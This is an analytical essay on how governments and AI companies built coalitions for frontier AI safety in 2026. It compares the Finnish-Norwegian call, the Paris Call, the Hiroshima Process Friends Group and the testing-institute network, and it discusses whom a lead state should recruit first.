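The official launch list has 22 signatories, none of them from France, Britain, Italy or Poland. Three are the foreign ministers of Bahrain, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates, and most of the rest are heads of state or government. The list remains open to leaders of other countries, but Karadeglija (2026), in *Canada joins calls for stronger oversight of AI*, still counted 20 countries two days after the launch.

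### The Paris Call

French President Emmanuel Macron brought together about 50 participants, many by video, on 9 November 2026. The meeting followed up on talks between political leaders and heads of AI companies at the G7 summit in Évian on 17 June, according to ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026). The main difference between the resulting text and the Finnish-Norwegian call is that developers also signed the French-led text.

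| | Finnish-Norwegian call | Paris Call |
|---|---|---|
| Form | Requests to companies, governments and UN members | Commitments by the signatories, with different duties for governments and developers |
| Testing | Mandatory before deployment, with independent evaluators | A common framework for evaluation. Developers support independent evaluation "as appropriate" |
| Incidents | Governments share reports of serious incidents | Companies and governments share information on serious incidents. Governments offer whistleblowers secure channels |
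| Shutdown | No provision | Developers install mechanisms to halt models, including during training and internal use |
| Large-scale damage | No provision | Governments recognise a need to clarify who is responsible, including for harm across borders |
| New institution | UN members explore creating one | Signatories explore whether a cooperation mechanism would help |

The Paris Call is the weaker text on testing. Developers that sign it need only support independent evaluation in a way that is "consistent with existing practices and arrangements", so a company that already lets some outsiders test its models may not have to change anything. The commitment may therefore have no depth. This could be because developers had to agree to the wording, whereas leaders can easily demand mandatory testing in a text that companies are not asked to sign.

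The shutdown clause is more demanding because it covers models that the public never sees. The common framework is also meant to address specific dangers, including cyberattacks, loss of human control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Developers also acknowledge the danger of people removing a model's safeguards, though they want to preserve the benefits of models whose parameters anyone can download.

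Florian Martin-Bariteau, who directs a technology law centre at the University of Ottawa, did not object to the content, but he told Global News that it would never work without regulators and people to follow up.

### Who signed in Paris

Six governments signed the Paris Call at its launch, according to the French presidency (relayed in dpa-AFX's *ROUNDUP/KI-Risiken*) and the Canadian prime minister's office: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway. The Dutch government adds Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom, and Global News also lists Japan among the supporters.

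Japan's chief cabinet secretary, Minoru Kihara, said that Japan had decided not to sign, according to El Balad's *رئيسة وزراء اليابان تدعو إلى تعاون دولي لمواجهة التحديات الأمنية للذكاء الاصطناعي*. The French presidency's account of the meeting also supports the guess that the Dutch government listed those who attended. It names leaders of eight other countries, which together with France are exactly the nine states on the Dutch list. The United Kingdom and Sierra Leone probably didn't sign either, but the evidence is less direct, since they are just missing from the French and Canadian lists.

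Ten companies signed: Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI, Sakana AI and Synthesia. ABC Color reports that executives from only seven companies attended the meeting, so at least three companies signed without an executive there. A Haber names the four civil-society bodies as LawZero, SaferAI, AI Safety Connect and Ifri.

The British, Japanese and Sierra Leonean leaders attended, as did representatives of the UN and the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries. The US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, also attended, but his government did not sign. The Chinese government stayed out, as did Google and Meta, according to BetaKit. dpa-AFX found no official EU representative on the list of participants, although the president of the European Commission had signed the Finnish-Norwegian call.

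At the launch in Paris, France signed along with five governments that had already joined the Finnish-Norwegian call. The other 15 of the call's 20 countries had not signed. France had added the companies, but it had recruited no government that Finland and Norway hadn't.

The Paris Call is open to new signatories, and Japan may still join. Kihara said on 10 November that Japan was still considering its response in light of international discussions and that it was too early to settle on a particular approach, according to ASCII's *高市首相、フロンティアAIの「制御の喪失」リスクに言及* (2026).

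France may have made it harder for Japan to sign by giving little notice. According to Jiji Press's *高市首相、ＡＩ対応で国際連携呼び掛け*, the invitation arrived only late in the previous week. That left Japan a few days to consult ministries about a text with commitments on liability, whistleblowers and incident reports. Attending was easier, and criticism of Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi for missing a G7 video call in October may have given her another reason to accept.

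At the Paris meeting, Takaichi promoted Japan's Hiroshima Process and said Japan would soon host an AI summit. The British prime minister, Andy Burnham, planned to make AI a priority of Britain's G20 presidency in 2027, according to Libnanews. A government that wants others to sign its own text next year has some reason not to sign someone else's now. None of these governments has said so, but if it is true, having several willing leaders can make a coalition smaller.

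### A middle power without frontier developers

Countries without a company at the frontier of AI, such as Finland and Norway, are more credible brokers because rivals have little reason to suspect them of proposing common tests to help a domestic company catch up. Finland's foreign minister said in *Speech by FM Elina Valtonen at Chatham House, London* that Europe needed secure access to computing power, but that this had "nothing to do with the race for frontier AI".

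A broker like Norway has almost nothing to offer or withhold. It trains no frontier models, so a promise to test its own would make nobody safer. It can contribute first only in other ways, such as funding evaluators or lending staff to a secretariat. Leaders from Europe, Africa, Asia, Oceania and North America signed the call within days of its launch, but the two states with the most advanced developers didn't, which suggests that brokering alone can attract wide support without bringing in the states whose developers matter most.

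The call still influenced what came after it. The Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) names the earlier call, the Hiroshima Process and the company commitments made in Seoul as having helped prepare for cooperation. Finland and Norway then signed the French text instead of insisting on their own.

Canada is harder to classify because it has a developer to promote. Its government announced a $1.6 billion investment in Cohere shortly before the Paris meeting. It is also putting $150 million into Canadian AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio's work on building safer AI. On 20 September, standing next to Macron, Prime Minister Mark Carney named the United States, China, France and Canada as the leaders in AI and urged them to work together on regulation, according to Yeni Şafak's *Carney urges major AI powers to ensure 'safe, effective' tech*.

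Carney had also talked to other leaders about a "technology stability" board to regulate AI. But when reporters asked his AI minister whether Canada was leading these efforts, the minister pointed to legislation at home and the money for Bengio. Karadeglija took this to mean that the government was not leading internationally. Canada apparently had nobody who would spend months recruiting other governments to the board, even though it had an idea and money.

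### A dominant power that rejects international control

The day after Finland and Norway launched their call, President Trump told the UN General Assembly that the United States would accept no "globalist scheme" for controlling AI. He said his government would encourage AI and not rein it in, though it would watch the technology closely and try to keep its lead safely and responsibly. *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (2026), a report by the Chinese state agency Xinhua published in Global Times, includes these remarks and also reports that Macron wanted every region to be able to audit AI models itself, without depending on a handful of companies.

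Trump's position was not new. Vice-President J.D. Vance warned at the Paris summit in February 2025 that excessive regulation could kill a booming industry, according to Europe 1's *Sommet de Paris*. The United States declined to sign the summit's declaration.

However, Trump's government is itself willing to control AI. In the summer of 2026, US export controls led to a complete suspension of Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for several weeks. Fortune (2026) describes two months in which the administration restricted some frontier systems and released others, with few rules and little transparency. The administration also talks to Beijing about AI and leads a coalition on chip supply chains. It seems to object to other governments having a say over American models.

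This leaves the United States with structural power that it won't use for an international safety commitment. A lead actor can still recruit without US support. Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI signed in Paris although their government did not, and Bessent's attendance suggests that Washington wanted to follow the discussion. But the companies know that their government can cut off a model's users overnight, and a foreign lead actor cannot protect them from that. If Washington told them to break a promise to foreign governments, they would probably break it.

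The wording of a text can also make it easier or harder for a reluctant power to join. An institution that verifies compliance and convenes states is close to what Trump rejected, whereas a government could use a shared format for test results without giving up any control. Stubb was willing to do without the UN to find wording that Washington could accept, but he kept a verifying and convening institution in the text.

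### A company that leads by example

AI companies led the discussion before most governments did. By June 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI were both calling for an international watchdog. Gizmodo reports that Anthropic had also written that slowing global AI development "would likely be a good thing" if it were possible. Støre told the press that he had launched his initiative because representatives of AI companies were worried about their own systems. In Young's terms, the companies were intellectual leaders, and their warnings were persuasive partly because they came from people who might have preferred to keep quiet.

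Anthropic was also the first to commit. In September 2026, Amodei proposed embedded evaluators, coordination between companies, and cooperation between states. Anthropic could take only the first of these steps by itself, and it promised to do so without waiting for others. OpenAI pledged to match it.

The pledge was well suited to leading by example. Rivals have reason to follow, because letting evaluators in makes their other promises easier to trust, and refusing may make them look as though they have something to hide. The first company also loses little if nobody follows, since hosting evaluators need not delay a release. If Anthropic had instead promised to hold back its next model for six months, it would have lost customers to OpenAI, which would have had a reason not to match the promise.

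But companies can match each other's pledges without forming a coalition, because they may not have agreed on who the evaluators are, what the evaluators may publish or when they can raise the alarm. A company that leads by pledging first also cannot make a reluctant rival follow, and rivals may suspect that it is proposing the rules it finds easiest to meet.

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, made a broader attempt. He spent months briefing the Trump administration, other company heads and European officials on his plan before publishing it in the summer of 2026. TechCentral's *The plan to stop AI from breaking the world* describes a standards body backed by the US government and funded by the developers. Developers would at first volunteer their models for review up to 30 days before release. If the tests worked well, developers would have to pass them to sell in the United States.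 Hassabis expected companies to take part early because being tested would mark them as frontier developers.

Within a day, the chief executives of Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI had welcomed the plan. This was good brokering, but they gave up nothing by endorsing a framework in a post. Amodei agreed with the plan's direction but wanted a federal agency with legal power to block unsafe models. Google, whose AI chief had drafted the plan, was missing from the Paris Call in November.

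### Whether only the United States can lead

Both Hassabis's plan and a proposal by Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, for an international forum would have the United States in charge. One can argue that no other arrangement would work:

1. A coalition reduces the main dangers of frontier AI only if the leading developers comply.
2. Most of the leading developers are American.
3. Developers accept costly limits only under pressure from a government that can hurt them.
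4. Only the US government can hurt American developers enough.
5. Therefore only the United States can lead a coalition that matters.

The leading developers have to comply, since they build the most capable models. Most of them are American, but this only partly supports the case for American leadership, because Chinese developers such as DeepSeek and Zhipu are closing in on the frontier. TechCentral points out that Hassabis does not explain how an American body would get them to submit their models. Zhipu's founder argues that security comes from broad access to AI, not from technological barriers. The United States could shut untested Chinese models out of its own market, but their developers could still train them and release them elsewhere, so American leadership may be necessary but not sufficient.

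Developers need a threat to make some commitments but not others. No government forced Anthropic to accept embedded evaluators or OpenAI to match the offer. Three large American companies signed the Paris Call when their own government had not. But none of these promises clearly required a company to delay a profitable model. Developers will probably share test formats and incident reports if a persuasive host asks, but a long pause in training would very likely require a government with power over all of them.

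Other governments have some of that power. The American companies sell abroad, and a group of states with large markets could require safety tests before granting access. Matthias Spielkamp of AlgorithmWatch, a civil-rights group in Berlin, thinks the EU doesn't need a new agreement. He argues in cash.ch's *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI* that a global accord would take years to negotiate, while the EU and the US government could restrain the leading developers now by consistently enforcing existing law. He thinks fines in the billions would quickly end irresponsible behaviour.

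This changes the prospects for the nine states that could achieve nothing when one dominant state stayed out. They contributed little because they had few developers of their own to restrain. If they can restrain the dominant state's developers by threatening to shut them out of their markets, each state's participation achieves more, and Snidal's small group becomes possible again. But developers may doubt that a government would carry out the threat, because shutting out the best models would also harm its own businesses, and Washington might retaliate.

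Even if all four premises were true, the conclusion wouldn't quite follow. The premises concern only one of Young's kinds of leadership, the power to make developers comply. Another government can still draft the text, convene the companies and settle the technical details. Wyckoff (2025) argues that only networked and distributed governance can keep up with AI, and that governments should expand it instead of centralizing. A coalition in which Finland and Norway supply the draft, France brings the companies and several testing institutes do the technical work would fit this description. It wouldn't have to find a new overall leader if one member lost interest.

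A distributed coalition can't make the United States accept a limit that it opposes, but waiting for the United States to lead would mean having no coalition until it agrees to. The United States stayed out of the Paris summit statement in 2025 and signed the one in New Delhi a year later, so its refusals don't always last. A lead actor can prepare for such a reversal by keeping the text open for later signature and starting with test methods that American developers already use.

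## Outreach through existing networks

Governments usually recruit for an AI commitment through groups that already meet for other reasons, such as the G7 or the OECD. These groups can tell the recruiter which officials handle AI in each capital, and those officials have some trust in each other because they have negotiated before. Their ministers already have meetings scheduled, and members are used to drafting texts together. The group may also have a secretariat that can write a questionnaire and remind members to answer it. When the G7's digital ministers wanted to discuss faster reporting of AI-assisted cyberattacks in October 2026, they held another meeting, their first since May according to Jiji Press' *G7 Ministers Vow Closer Cooperation on AI Safety*.

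Recruiting through an existing network also has limits. The network's founders chose its members for some other purpose, so the states that matter most for AI may be missing, as China is from the G7. Networks also have political alignments, and governments outside a network may see an invitation from it as a request to take sides. All ten signatories of the San Francisco Declaration on AI supply chains already took part in Pax Silica, an American-led initiative on technology supply chains, according to VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026). When asked whether the agreement could affect the coming summit between Trump and Xi, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson said that China opposed closed, exclusive groupings.

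### The Hiroshima Process

G7 leaders started the Hiroshima AI Process at their summit in Japan in May 2023. On 30 October they agreed on guiding principles and a code of conduct for organisations that develop advanced AI. The code lists 11 voluntary actions, including identifying risks, reporting publicly, securing models and marking AI-generated content, according to *Hiroshima AI Process*, a timeline by the AI policy group CAIDP.

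Japan then used the OECD's annual ministerial meeting to recruit more governments. On 2 May 2024, Prime Minister Fumio Kishida launched the Hiroshima AI Process Friends Group at a side event there. The event lasted about 20 minutes, according to Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs (2024), and the group began with 49 countries and regions. Joining requires very little of a government, because members support "the spirit" of the process without promising any particular conduct, and the code they support is addressed to companies and other developers.

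The table is based on membership lists and announcements from the Japanese government, including the *News & Updates* of its Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications. The totals count the EU as one member.

| Date | Who joined | Total |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | The G7 core: Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the United Kingdom, the United States and the EU | 8 |
| 2 May 2024 | All other OECD members except Israel and Switzerland; also Argentina, Bulgaria, Croatia, Cyprus, India, Laos, Malta, Romania, Serbia, Singapore, Thailand and the United Arab Emirates | 49 |
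| May to December 2024 | Kenya, Brunei, Nigeria, Israel, Cambodia, Viet Nam | 55 |
| March to October 2025 | Malaysia, Indonesia, Egypt | 58 |
| By March 2026 | Eight more, probably including Peru and Switzerland | 66 |

OECD members made up 36 of the 48 states on the Friends Group's launch list. Israel joined within six weeks. Switzerland and Peru were not on the October 2025 list in *Latest Update on the Hiroshima AI Process Friends Group and Partners’ Community* (2025), published by Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications, but both sent ministers to the group's meeting in Tokyo the following March.

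After the launch, Japan recruited mostly in other regions. Of the nine states that joined between May 2024 and October 2025, five are in Southeast Asia and three in Africa.

Many members are not very active. Thirty-four of the 66 attended the Tokyo meeting, and nine of those sent ministers, according to Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications' *Outcome of the Second In-Person Meeting* (2026). There the Hiroshima AI Process Friends Group (2026) adopted an action plan of workshops, websites and courses that members and partner organisations volunteer to run. Ministries or agencies of only four member states lead any of these activities: Japan, Singapore, Thailand and Egypt. All but Japan are outside both the G7 and the OECD, and Egypt had been a member of the group for about a year at most. So some of the states that Japan recruited from outside the G7 and OECD do more for the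 group than most of the OECD members that joined at the start.

### Company reports through the OECD

The G7 also needed a way to reach the companies its code addresses. It had no secretariat for this, so in 2024, under Italy's presidency, it asked the OECD to design a way to monitor who applied the code (UK government, 2024). Twenty organisations from ten countries took part in a pilot, and the OECD opened the reporting framework in February 2025.

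The OECD's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework* invites organisations that develop AI, and those that only use it, to answer structured questions about the code's 11 actions, such as how they assess risks or handle incidents. The OECD publishes the answers in full under each organisation's name but does not review or verify them.

By the end of November 2026, the OECD had published 60 reports from about 44 organisations, 25 of them from 2025 and 35 from October and November 2026. Of the 25 organisations that reported in 2025, 16 had reported again and nine, including Amazon and SoftBank, had not yet.

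The second round was larger partly because the OECD had made reporting easier. The version of the questionnaire it launched in June 2026 has more closed questions, and different questions for model developers, application developers and users of AI. According to Alliancy's *Hiroshima AI cherche encore ses locuteurs pour devenir un standard mondial*, the OECD's deputy secretary-general said the organisation had designed the change to encourage smaller firms to take part.

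Companies also seem more likely to report when their own government is promoting the framework. Nine of the first 25 organisations were Japanese and none was French. In 2026, when France chaired the G7, ten of the 19 new organisations were French. But Italy chaired the G7 while the OECD was designing the framework, and no Italian company has reported.

Cohere is the only well-known model developer among the 19 organisations that reported for the first time. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft had all reported in the first round. Meta, xAI and the Chinese developers have never reported, and neither has Mistral AI, although it signed the Paris Call. Every report so far comes from an organisation based in a Friends Group country, so the OECD's framework has not reached companies outside the countries whose governments Japan had already recruited.

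### The network of AI safety institutes

A second network connects the state bodies that test advanced models. Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States founded it in November 2024. It still had the same ten members when they met in Seoul in July 2026, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). The Friends Group, by contrast, grew from 55 to 66 members between December 2024 and March 2026. A likely reason is that a government can join the Friends Group by expressing support, but it needs staff who can test a model before it has much to offer the testing bodies.

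The International Network of AI Safety Institutes became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science at a meeting in San Diego in December 2025, with the United Kingdom as coordinator. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* says the new name reflects the network's evolving priorities. The Trump administration had already removed "safety" from the name of the American institute, now the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and later removed it from the name of the institute's industry consortium. FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members* describes this as a continuing shift away from safety, though the consortium's new working groups still cover risks, testing and chemical and biological security.

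A lead actor might hope that ties between technical staff will outlast changes of government. The network is a fair test of this, because the Biden administration helped to found it two months before leaving office. The United States has remained a member under the new administration, which dislikes the word "safety" but apparently still sees a use for better measurement. Its standards agency published the network's joint text on automated testing, *NIST's International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas*. The members have also run joint tests and completed their first guidance for outside evaluators.

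Access to the models themselves has been less reliable. In September 2026 Bloomberg reported that the Trump administration had told OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from other parties until American authorities had judged the models secure. Anthropic then stopped British officials from reviewing its Claude Mythos 5.1, according to LBC's *White House reinstates UK access to new AI models for safety tests*. The ban came even though Britain's institute coordinated the network and worked closely with both companies and its American counterpart.

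Politicians won back Britain's access to AI models before their release. Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, lobbied for it, and the White House reversed its decision in October. He credited a summit with King Charles III that had brought together ministers and technology executives. Asked how long the arrangement would last, he said that a country relying on someone else's technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome", as Bloomberg reports in NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*.

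The British and Canadian institutes have had an easier time. Their governments announced a partnership in May 2024 and renewed it in October 2026, after both countries had changed prime ministers. According to The St Kitts Nevis Observer's *Great Britain* (2026), they now plan regular exchanges on what frontier models can do and will share sensitive reports through the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance that also includes the United States, Australia and New Zealand. A small, old network has an advantage for sharing incident reports, which may contain secrets that a government would never send to 66 members. But successive leaders in both countries favoured cooperation, so the changes of prime minister barely tested the technical ties.

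### The declaration on military AI

The United States recruited for its Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy without relying on a single group of countries. It proposed the text in February 2023 at a summit on military AI that the Netherlands and South Korea hosted in The Hague, and an American official invited all states to join, according to the IET, a British engineering body.

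On 1 November 2023, as governments gathered at Bletchley Park, Vice-President Kamala Harris announced that 32 states had endorsed the US declaration on military AI, according to the Lieber Institute's *The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy*. Later that month the United States hosted the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit in San Francisco, and the South China Morning Post reported that 45 countries had joined the declaration. Vergun's *U.S. Endorses Responsible AI Measures for Global Militaries* puts the total at 47 shortly afterwards. The United States thus used its own and other governments' summits to announce new members, without depending on any one summit's guest list.

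Most of the declaration's supporters were familiar partners. The South China Morning Post names ten of them, including Australia, Finland, Japan and Singapore, and all ten became founding members of the Friends Group six months later. China joined neither the declaration nor the group. The open invitation also attracted states that the OECD route did not. CNAS's *The Next Step in Military AI Multilateralism* (2024) lists Libya and the Dominican Republic among the endorsers, but neither country was in the Friends Group in October 2025.

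The declaration calls for more than the Friends Group does, including human accountability within a chain of command and appropriate safeguards throughout a system's life. However, it also recognises that states interpret "artificial intelligence" and "autonomy" differently. A state with few such weapons could endorse the declaration without changing anything.

### Other channels

Several larger networks have members that the Hiroshima Process had not reached by October 2025. The table compares their membership with the Friends Group list from that month and counts only states.

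| Channel | Member states | In the Friends Group | Not in it | Are the US and China members? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| G20 | 19 | 14 | 5 | Both |
| Commonwealth | 56 | 12 | 44 | Neither |
| ASEAN | 11 | 8 | 3 | Neither |
| African Union | 55 | 3 | 52 | Neither |
| United Nations | 193 | 57 | 136 | Both |

The G20 would add only five states, but one of them is China. Britain will hold the group's presidency in 2027, and Andy Burnham told the UN General Assembly that he wanted to act as an "honest broker" and draw up a single set of global principles and standards for frontier AI. Britain has a respected testing institute and coordinates the network of institutes. But it depends on the United States for early access to models, which makes it harder to mediate between Washington and Beijing. The G20 works by consensus, so Trump could block a text that he regards as international control. A text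 that he and Xi both accept would probably be general.

A summit can still be useful when a network's members reach no agreement as a group, because two rivals can negotiate there without inviting the others to join them. The United States and China planned to use the APEC summit in Shenzhen in November 2026 to work out how to warn each other about AI safety problems and share ways of testing advanced systems. VOA, citing Reuters, reported that an emergency notification mechanism the two countries had discussed in September was not yet operational.

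Japan has used the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN) more than any other regional channel. ASEAN has its own guide to AI governance, and Singapore, which chairs its working group on the subject, is leading work with Japan to map that guide against the Hiroshima code. Governments can then see how much of the code they already follow, which is easier than negotiating another text. Thailand is hosting a workshop with the OECD, Britain and Japan to gather Southeast Asian views on the OECD's policy tools.

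Recruiting through the Commonwealth and the African Union could add many more signatories but few frontier developers, because hardly any of their members have one. Both groups are easy to approach, since Britain and Canada belong to the Commonwealth and want a coalition, and the African Union has a seat in the G20.

The UN is the only channel open to every state, and it has begun to build institutions for AI. Finlay (2026), in *AI Will Affect Everyone's Future. Its Governance Can't Belong to a Few*, contrasts the G7's meeting of leaders and chief executives with the UN's scientific panel, a group of 40 researchers that all 193 member states established by resolution. The panel published its first assessment in July 2026, shortly before governments met in Geneva for the first UN dialogue on AI governance. Finlay, who heads the non-profit Partnership on AI, proposes linking the panel to the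 institutes' network. That could give states without an institute some influence over how the network's ten members measure risk.

The UN is not politically neutral, however. Trump rejected international control of AI in front of the General Assembly, while China uses the UN to recruit for its own network, a group of friends for cooperation on AI capacity-building that it chairs with Zambia. According to People's Daily Online, a Chinese state outlet, more than 120 representatives of over 50 countries and international organisations attended a meeting at UN headquarters in May 2026. The Hiroshima group has about as many members as there were countries and organisations at this meeting. The Chinese-led group offers help with using AI, which may appeal more to a poor country without AI companies than a code of conduct for such companies.

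### Who joined without a prior tie

The Friends Group list of October 2025 allows a rough test of the objection that networks recruit only governments that would have signed anyway. Of its 57 states, 37 belonged to the OECD and five more to the EU. Among the other 15, India, Indonesia, Kenya, Nigeria, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates had signed the Bletchley Declaration in 2023. Of the remaining nine, six are members of ASEAN, with which Japan has worked for decades, and the other three are Argentina, Serbia and Egypt.

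Almost every government that joined had some earlier connection, but a connection did not guarantee joining. China, Brazil, Saudi Arabia, Rwanda, Ukraine and the Philippines had also signed at Bletchley, and none of them was on the October 2025 list. Viet Nam and Malaysia had ties to Japan from the start but joined seven months or more after the launch. Outreach through the network may have persuaded them, or they may only have needed time to get approval at home. Membership lists don't show whether a government changed its mind or was just slow to join.

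The United Arab Emirates shows how quickly a new recruit can become a regular signatory. The National (2024) reported that it was the only Arab founder of the Friends Group. By November 2026 it had also joined the Finnish-Norwegian call and the San Francisco Declaration, and signed a declaration in Paris on protecting children from untested models. Another signature from the UAE is now weaker evidence of a recruiter's skill than the first one was.

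An open summit reaches further than any of these clubs. The New Delhi declaration had 91 endorsers, including international organisations, after Bangladesh, Costa Rica and Guatemala signed late, according to World Trade Scanner's *Signatories Rise to 91 as More Countries Join New Delhi Declaration* (2026). As with the military declaration, an open invitation and undemanding terms brought in states that no club had recruited.

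Japan has also approached governments outside its group individually. In March 2026 it invited AI officials from Brazil and six Southeast Asian countries to spend a week visiting companies and meeting Japanese policymakers, according to the Japanese foreign ministry's *Visit Program to Japan for AI Policy Officials from the Global South* (2026). The visit coincided with the Friends Group's Tokyo meeting, which Brazil attended as an observer. In May the Philippines, which had also been invited, signed a statement of intent with Japan to cooperate on AI, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Japan and Philippines signed joint statement of intent on establishment of cooperation* (2026). Brazil and the Philippines had both signed an AI safety declaration at Bletchley before Japan approached them.

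## Whom to recruit first

A lead actor that can reach many governments still has to choose which to approach first. The order matters because the first members usually write the terms, and latecomers can do little except accept or refuse them. A lead actor can start with a small core of demanding states and admit others later. It can collect as many signatures as possible on a loose text and try to tighten it afterwards. Or it can seek agreement between the United States and China before turning to other countries.

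### The argument for a small core

Multilateral organisations tend to start small and grow. In *Managing the Evolution of Multilateralism*, Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1998) explain why a state that wants to create one might admit the keenest states first. These states can set demanding terms, which others later accept in order to join, whereas reluctant early members help to set shallow terms that may be hard to deepen. Downs and colleagues argue that admitting members in this order greatly eases the trade-off between broad membership and deep commitments. They test the claim on the history of the European Union and on twenty environmental agreements.

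Suppose ten states negotiate how long developers must test a model before releasing it. State 1 wants one week, state 2 wants two, and so on up to state 10, which wants ten. They decide by consensus. If all ten write the text together, state 1 can hold out for one week, and the others will accept because one week is better than none.

Now suppose that states 8, 9 and 10 write the text alone and settle on eight weeks, the most that state 8 wants. The other seven can either join on those terms or stay out. If the benefits of membership would make each state accept up to three weeks more than it wants, states 5, 6 and 7 join. The six members together require 48 weeks of testing, compared with ten weeks when all ten states wrote the text. Even if the others had persuaded state 1 to accept four weeks, its limit, the total would have been only 40.

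States 5, 6 and 7 would still prefer shorter tests, but any founder can block a change. Downs and colleagues call such a result a structure-induced equilibrium, an outcome that lasts because of the group's rules. If the lead actor starts with everybody, the same rules work against it because state 1 can block every extension beyond one week.

Majority voting would make the core less secure. With six members, the three that want shorter tests are one vote short of a majority. If state 4 joined, four of the seven members could cut the tests to seven weeks. Founders therefore have to settle how members can change the text before they admit anyone who wants to weaken it.

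For AI, this strategy works only if the text lasts. Each summit so far has produced a new text, so the next host can invite state 1 to help write the next one, and eight weeks may become one week again. The core must also be large enough for its members to gain by complying.

However, the willing states may have little frontier development to restrain. Finland and Norway might well accept long tests, but neither has a frontier developer. If states 1 and 2 host all the frontier developers, eight weeks of testing in the six other states will not delay any frontier model unless those six make the testing a condition for selling models in their markets.

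A small group doesn't necessarily set demanding terms either. The Paris Call began with only six governments, yet its testing clause was weak. A core group's terms are demanding when the lead actor has left out, for now, those who want weaker ones.

### Eleven founders and 95 latecomers

The Proliferation Security Initiative is a voluntary arrangement for stopping shipments of weapons of mass destruction, the missiles that carry them and related materials. President George W. Bush announced it on 31 May 2003. Over the next three months or so, the United States wrote a Statement of Interdiction Principles with Australia, Japan and eight European countries, and the eleven governments released it in Paris on 4 September, according to the White House's *Statement by the Press Secretary* (2003).

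Participants in the Proliferation Security Initiative undertake not to engage in weapons-related trade with countries of concern, and to let their own ships and aircraft be searched when under suspicion. Any state can join by endorsing the initiative's principles, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Proliferation Security Initiative (PSI) At a Glance*. The Congressional Research Service's *Proliferation Security Initiative (PSI)* reports that 105 countries and the Holy See had done so by June 2018. The group had grown almost tenfold without the founders having to negotiate a new text with each recruit.

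The later endorsers accepted the same principles as the founders but could choose how much to do. The principles are non-binding, and participants act under existing national powers and international law. In the early years, some states only attended exercises or information meetings. The initiative has no secretariat, and an experts group of 21 participants plans its activities. If all eleven founders belong to that group, only ten of the 95 later participants do.

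The founders widened the group without weakening the text, which is consistent with the argument for recruiting a core group first. The number of endorsements is much weaker evidence of how many latecomers changed their conduct, because a state that never expected to stop a ship could endorse the principles while changing almost nothing it did.

The G7 recruited in the same order for the Hiroshima Process, but it asked even less of latecomers, who support only "the spirit" of the process.

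Wide membership also helps more against smuggling than it does with frontier AI. A smuggler can avoid the ports of eleven countries by using a twelfth, so almost any state with a port is a useful member, while a state without a frontier developer adds little to a promise to test frontier models. And the proliferation initiative had the United States among its founders, an advantage that a core of middle powers would lack when recruiting others.

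### The resentment of latecomers

States that had no part in writing the rules may resent them and set up their own group. China objected early on to the Proliferation Security Initiative. According to SIPRI's *The Proliferation Security Initiative*, China was notable among the states that feared the initiative might involve activities international law did not authorise.

China now objects more broadly to exclusive groups in AI, in response to Pax Silica, the American-led supply-chain initiative. Pax Silica has grown much as Downs and colleagues would recommend. VOA reports that six governments signed its founding declaration in December 2025. Eleven months later, those six and four others signed the San Francisco Declaration. As the group grew, its members also agreed to do more. They plan working groups and will help enforce each other's rules on sensitive technology.

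*Beijing Bristles As US, 9 Allies Sign AI Supply Chain Pact* (Tseng, 2026) reports that on 16 November 2026, the day after the signing, the Chinese foreign ministry spokeswoman Mao Ning called AI "a shared asset of humanity" and said that countries should not draw ideological lines or form exclusive groupings. Her colleague Lin Jian had taken a similar position in August, when asked about reports that Washington planned to warn signatories of its AI Opportunity Statement against joining initiatives with incompatible requirements. He said that every country had the right to choose its own partners and that China opposed "bloc confrontation" (Sajid, 2026, *China says nations free to choose AI models*).

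In July 2026, 29 countries signed an agreement to establish a rival intergovernmental body, the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, based in Shanghai. The agreement doesn't show that exclusion drove them to it, since a government may want to host an international organisation anyway.

A rival group can still weaken a core. In the testing example, suppose the states outside the core set up a group with a three-week rule and comparable benefits. State 5 would leave the core to join them, because it wants five weeks, which is closer to three than to the core's eight.

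The San Francisco Declaration is a poor guide to how China would react to a core group that dealt only with safety. Its signatories want to keep sensitive technology away from "hostile actors", and around the same time the US Commerce Department moved to stop Chinese companies from using advanced American chips in third countries. China had reason to dislike both, whatever the membership rules. A coalition that published its test protocols and admitted any state that adopted them would be harder to call exclusive.

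Mao's objection also had little immediate effect. Xi Jinping received Donald Trump in Shenzhen three days later, and AI was on the agenda.

### A broad text that might tighten later

The New Delhi Declaration of February 2026 is the clearest test of recruiting broadly from the start. India got 86 states to sign, by AFP's count, and other governments joined later. Both China and the United States signed, although the United States had refused to sign in Paris a year earlier.

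In return, the text stayed voluntary and committed its signatories to very little. Based on the testing example, we would expect roughly this result when the most reluctant state helps write the terms, although it isn't clear which governments weakened the wording. Loose terms don't guarantee signatures, either. The United States and the United Kingdom both declined to sign the 2025 Paris statement, which was also voluntary.

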